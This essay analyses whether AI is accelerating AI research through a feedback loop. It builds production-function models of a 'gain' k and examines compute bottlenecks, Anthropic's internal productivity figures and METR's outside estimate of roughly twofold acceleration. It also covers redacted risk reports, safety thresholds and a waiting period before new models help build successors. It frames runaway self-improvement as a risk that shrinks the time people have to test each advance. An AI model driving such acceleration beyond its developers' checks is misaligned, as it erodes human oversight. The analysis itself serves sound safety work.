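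Comparing different fields can't settle the question either, because the fields with the best evaluators have other advantages. Experiments in programming and mathematics take few resources, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why so many researchers work in those fields. A fair test would change only the evaluator and keep the task, the model and the budget the same. The DeepSWE experiment comes closest, but the ranking of evaluators alone doesn't explain its result. Both searches had the benchmark's tests, and the one that added a learned judge, a less reliable kind of evaluator, produced the better coder.

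## AI research as a feedback loop: what has been measured

Most self-improving programs rewrite a scaffold around a language model that somebody else trained. An AI laboratory also trains the models themselves, and its latest model now helps write the code and run the experiments for the next one. The self-improving system is then the whole laboratory, including its people and chips. We can estimate how much research the laboratory does, how much progress that research produces, and how much further research that progress makes possible.

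### Whether research keeps up with difficulty

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how fast discoveries arrive for a given amount of effort. Cunningham and colleagues begin with one that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms. A doubles when the laboratory can train an equally good model with half the computing. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

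Let E be the laboratory's research effort. Apart from a constant that sets the units, A then grows at a proportional rate of

E^λ / A^β

Here λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above 0 and effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises. A laboratory must then keep adding effort to improve at a steady rate.

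Better algorithms also produce better AI, which can do some of the research. Suppose effort rises with efficiency as E = A^θ. The growth rate becomes A^(λθ − β), which rises with A only if λθ is greater than β. We can write this as a gain:

k = λθ/β

Steady growth requires research effort to rise in proportion to A^(β/λ), while the effort the AI supplies rises in proportion to A^θ. So k compares the extra research an improvement brings with the extra research the next improvement needs. Growth accelerates if k is above 1 and slows if k is below 1.

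For example, suppose λ and β are both 1, so each doubling of A takes twice as much effort as the last, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If θ is 0.5, each doubling increases research by 41%, but the next three doublings still take 17, 24 and 34 months. If θ is 1.5, each doubling increases research by 183%, and the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months.

The ratio λ/β is easier to measure than either number alone. If A grows steadily while effort also grows, the extra effort must be just cancelling the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing steadily.

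Each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more research than the last, so counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research. For AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which means each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. An AI laboratory would therefore need much stronger feedback than a chip company to keep accelerating.

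### When experiments are scarce

Better AI directly supplies more thinking, but research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

The table shows how many times as much research the laboratory would do if AI multiplied the amount of thinking while the supply of experiments stayed fixed. It uses a standard economic formula that gives thinking and experiments equal weight.

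| How easily thinking can replace experiments | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | No limit on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With difficulty (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Fairly easily (elasticity 1) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In the second row, AI researchers are very useful at first, but even an infinite number of them could at most double the laboratory's research. The gain could start above 1 and fall towards zero, so early measurements might be misleading.

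Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how replaceable experiments are by studying how laboratories' choices varied with the relative prices of researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Other evidence suggests that limited computing could hold back progress even if ideas were plentiful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training brought a 2.5-fold gain a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements may therefore depend on having more computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 leaves it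 at 100.

They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Laboratories knew they would soon have larger computers, so they had good reason to look for algorithms suited to those computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, laboratories might look for different algorithms and find them. Past data can't easily distinguish these explanations, because the largest computers grew throughout the period.

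### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw a graph to deal with several kinds of feedback at once. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow leads from each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and the strengths of separate loops are added together. With people and chips held constant, progress accelerates if a 1% rise in A raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% in total.

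Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency directly raises discovery by 0.2%. It also raises AI capability by 1.2%, and each 1% of capability raises discovery by 0.5%. The loop through capability therefore adds 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, for a total of 0.8. This is below 1, so growth slows. If AI becomes better at research and the 0.5 rises to 0.7, the total becomes 0.2 + 0.84 = 1.04, and growth accelerates. A fairly small change in one effect can therefore switch the whole laboratory from slowing to accelerating growth.

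The same method shows how an acceleration can end. Suppose training has two stages that cost $1 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage 100 times cheaper cuts the total from $2 million to $1.01 million. Making it another 100 times cheaper saves less than $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It can also end because one component reaches its limit. For instance, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

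Revenue adds more loops, because a better model earns money that can buy chips and data. If the research loop contributes 0.6, the extra chips and data for training 0.3, and the extra chips for research 0.2, the total is 1.1. The company's progress would accelerate even though its research loop alone is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their calculation and expect them to work more slowly.

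They also distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that are useful in the wider economy. Only the first kind has to feed back into research. An AI could keep getting better at making training runs cheaper while improving much more slowly at running a hospital.

### A calculation with a movable answer

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research needed for the next one. To reach the dividing line, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double a laboratory's research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

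Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the rise would have had to be nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

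The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates differ. In this table the other values stay the same.

| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | λ/β | Extra research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main phase of training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value Cunningham and colleagues use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
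| 10-fold (all of training, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the last estimate is right, the observed 9% would already be above the threshold. But if total research effort is growing faster than the threefold a year assumed in the calculation, each unit of effort brings less progress than assumed, and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

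The 9% is also an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest point, which determines whether progress is accelerating now, may therefore be worth much more than the average one.

### What the figures from Anthropic count

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026, but that share doesn't measure how much more research Anthropic does. If programmers used to write 100 lines a day and Claude now writes 80 of the same 100, output hasn't changed. But Anthropic's contributors did merge more code: eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

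Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa (2026) finds that every standard model he considers implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

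The proviso is hard to check, because AI may write longer programs or programs that people wouldn't previously have bothered with. A commenter on Kwa's argument described using AI to test more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. The amount of code can then rise much faster than its value. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in its survey of technical workers. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but the nine extra charts may be of little use.

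In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact percentages may be less reliable than the upward trend. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude did 26% of a fixed list of tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would finish at most 1.35 times as fast.

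The type of task also matters. According to the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Making training code faster is an optimisation problem, and the result is easy to test by timing the code. A large speed-up is useful evidence of how well models do that task, but it may be only weak evidence of how well they would choose which model to build next.

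The evidence on research decisions is more mixed. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Outside researchers got a less favourable result when they tested AI on whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two projects, with research questions taken from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can do all the engineering and still not produce acceptable research.

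Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* also covers more than the amount of code, and describes OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Code output can rise while those results stay flat, because AI may take over more of the routine work while making little progress on the hardest tasks, which may delay the rest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the Anthropic figures above come from the company's own records or staff. An outside group, METR, has since examined some of the unpublished data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

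Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main statistical evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

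| What the estimate covers | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the gap between the first two rows to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure when it includes all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

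METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

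Staff estimates point in the same direction but are much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham and colleagues' main assumptions, a true doubling of research effort would put the loop above the threshold for acceleration if the new model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

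METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against the view that experiments tightly limit progress, at least for one well-funded company over one year. METR isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

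Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

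METR was free to reach its own conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may welcome evidence of fast progress. METR's independence reduces concern about this incentive, but outsiders still have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

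### Whether the system card says something different

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's estimate of a doubling measures something different, the whole change in the rate of progress, whatever caused it. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. According to thezvi, the system card put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, which is compatible with 1.8. METR also had later data and data from newer models.

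Anthropic's August risk report is disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

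The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The benchmark data don't show whether AI's own contribution is above or below 2, because the confidence interval for the total acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

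### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Suppose that three laboratories each take 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and that each generation improves on the last by the same amount. All three then begin to use AI in their research.

| What AI changes | Months for successive generations |
|---|---|
| It does half the tasks, but people still need 12 months for the rest | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
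| It makes research twice as fast, once | 12, 6, 6, 6 |
| Each generation makes the next 10% faster to develop | 12, 10.9, 9.9, 9.0 |

The first laboratory has automated a large share of its work but is no faster, because its slowest tasks still determine how long the work takes. The automation may save a lot of money or give staff more free time.

The second has had a one-off speed-up. After three years it is well ahead of the others but no longer accelerating. METR's main estimate describes a change of this kind, from one roughly straight line to a steeper one. A single change like this can't show that more will follow, but it doesn't rule out further acceleration either. METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen again.

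Only the third laboratory has a gain above 1, provided that it keeps its staff and chips constant. Its progress looks unimpressive at first, like that of a laboratory just past the threshold in Burtsev's delayed-feedback model. Its ninth generation is the first that it develops faster than the second laboratory does.

Anthropic hasn't kept its inputs constant. METR found that training compute didn't grow faster than before, which is a good reason to rule out compute as the cause of the acceleration. But compute was still growing, and the recent rate of progress may depend on that growth, so the finding doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

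A large acceleration could be dangerous even without a gain above 1, and could come before AI automates all research. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for not accounting for this possibility. If two years of progress happen in one, there is half as much time to test each advance, even if the pace never rises again.

### Acting before the measurements are settled

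Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, says in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. Anthropic has begun to act on forecasts as well as measurements. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, it said that it had met its twofold threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a system card dated one day earlier says Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the system card covers only that model, while Anthropic also considered future models in the filing.

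By the end of November the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI can't yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

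He compares the waiting period to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, which lowers k. A waiting period makes each round longer without changing the gain, so its effect is closer to that of the delayed neutrons that made the Chicago pile slow enough to control. In Burtsev's model, with R at 1.5 and a half-year delay, a laboratory's lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Adding a 14-day waiting period would lower that limit to 2.1-fold, and adding 90 days would lower it to 1.7-fold. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the limit would be about 130-fold a year without a waiting period and 3.4-fold with 90 days.
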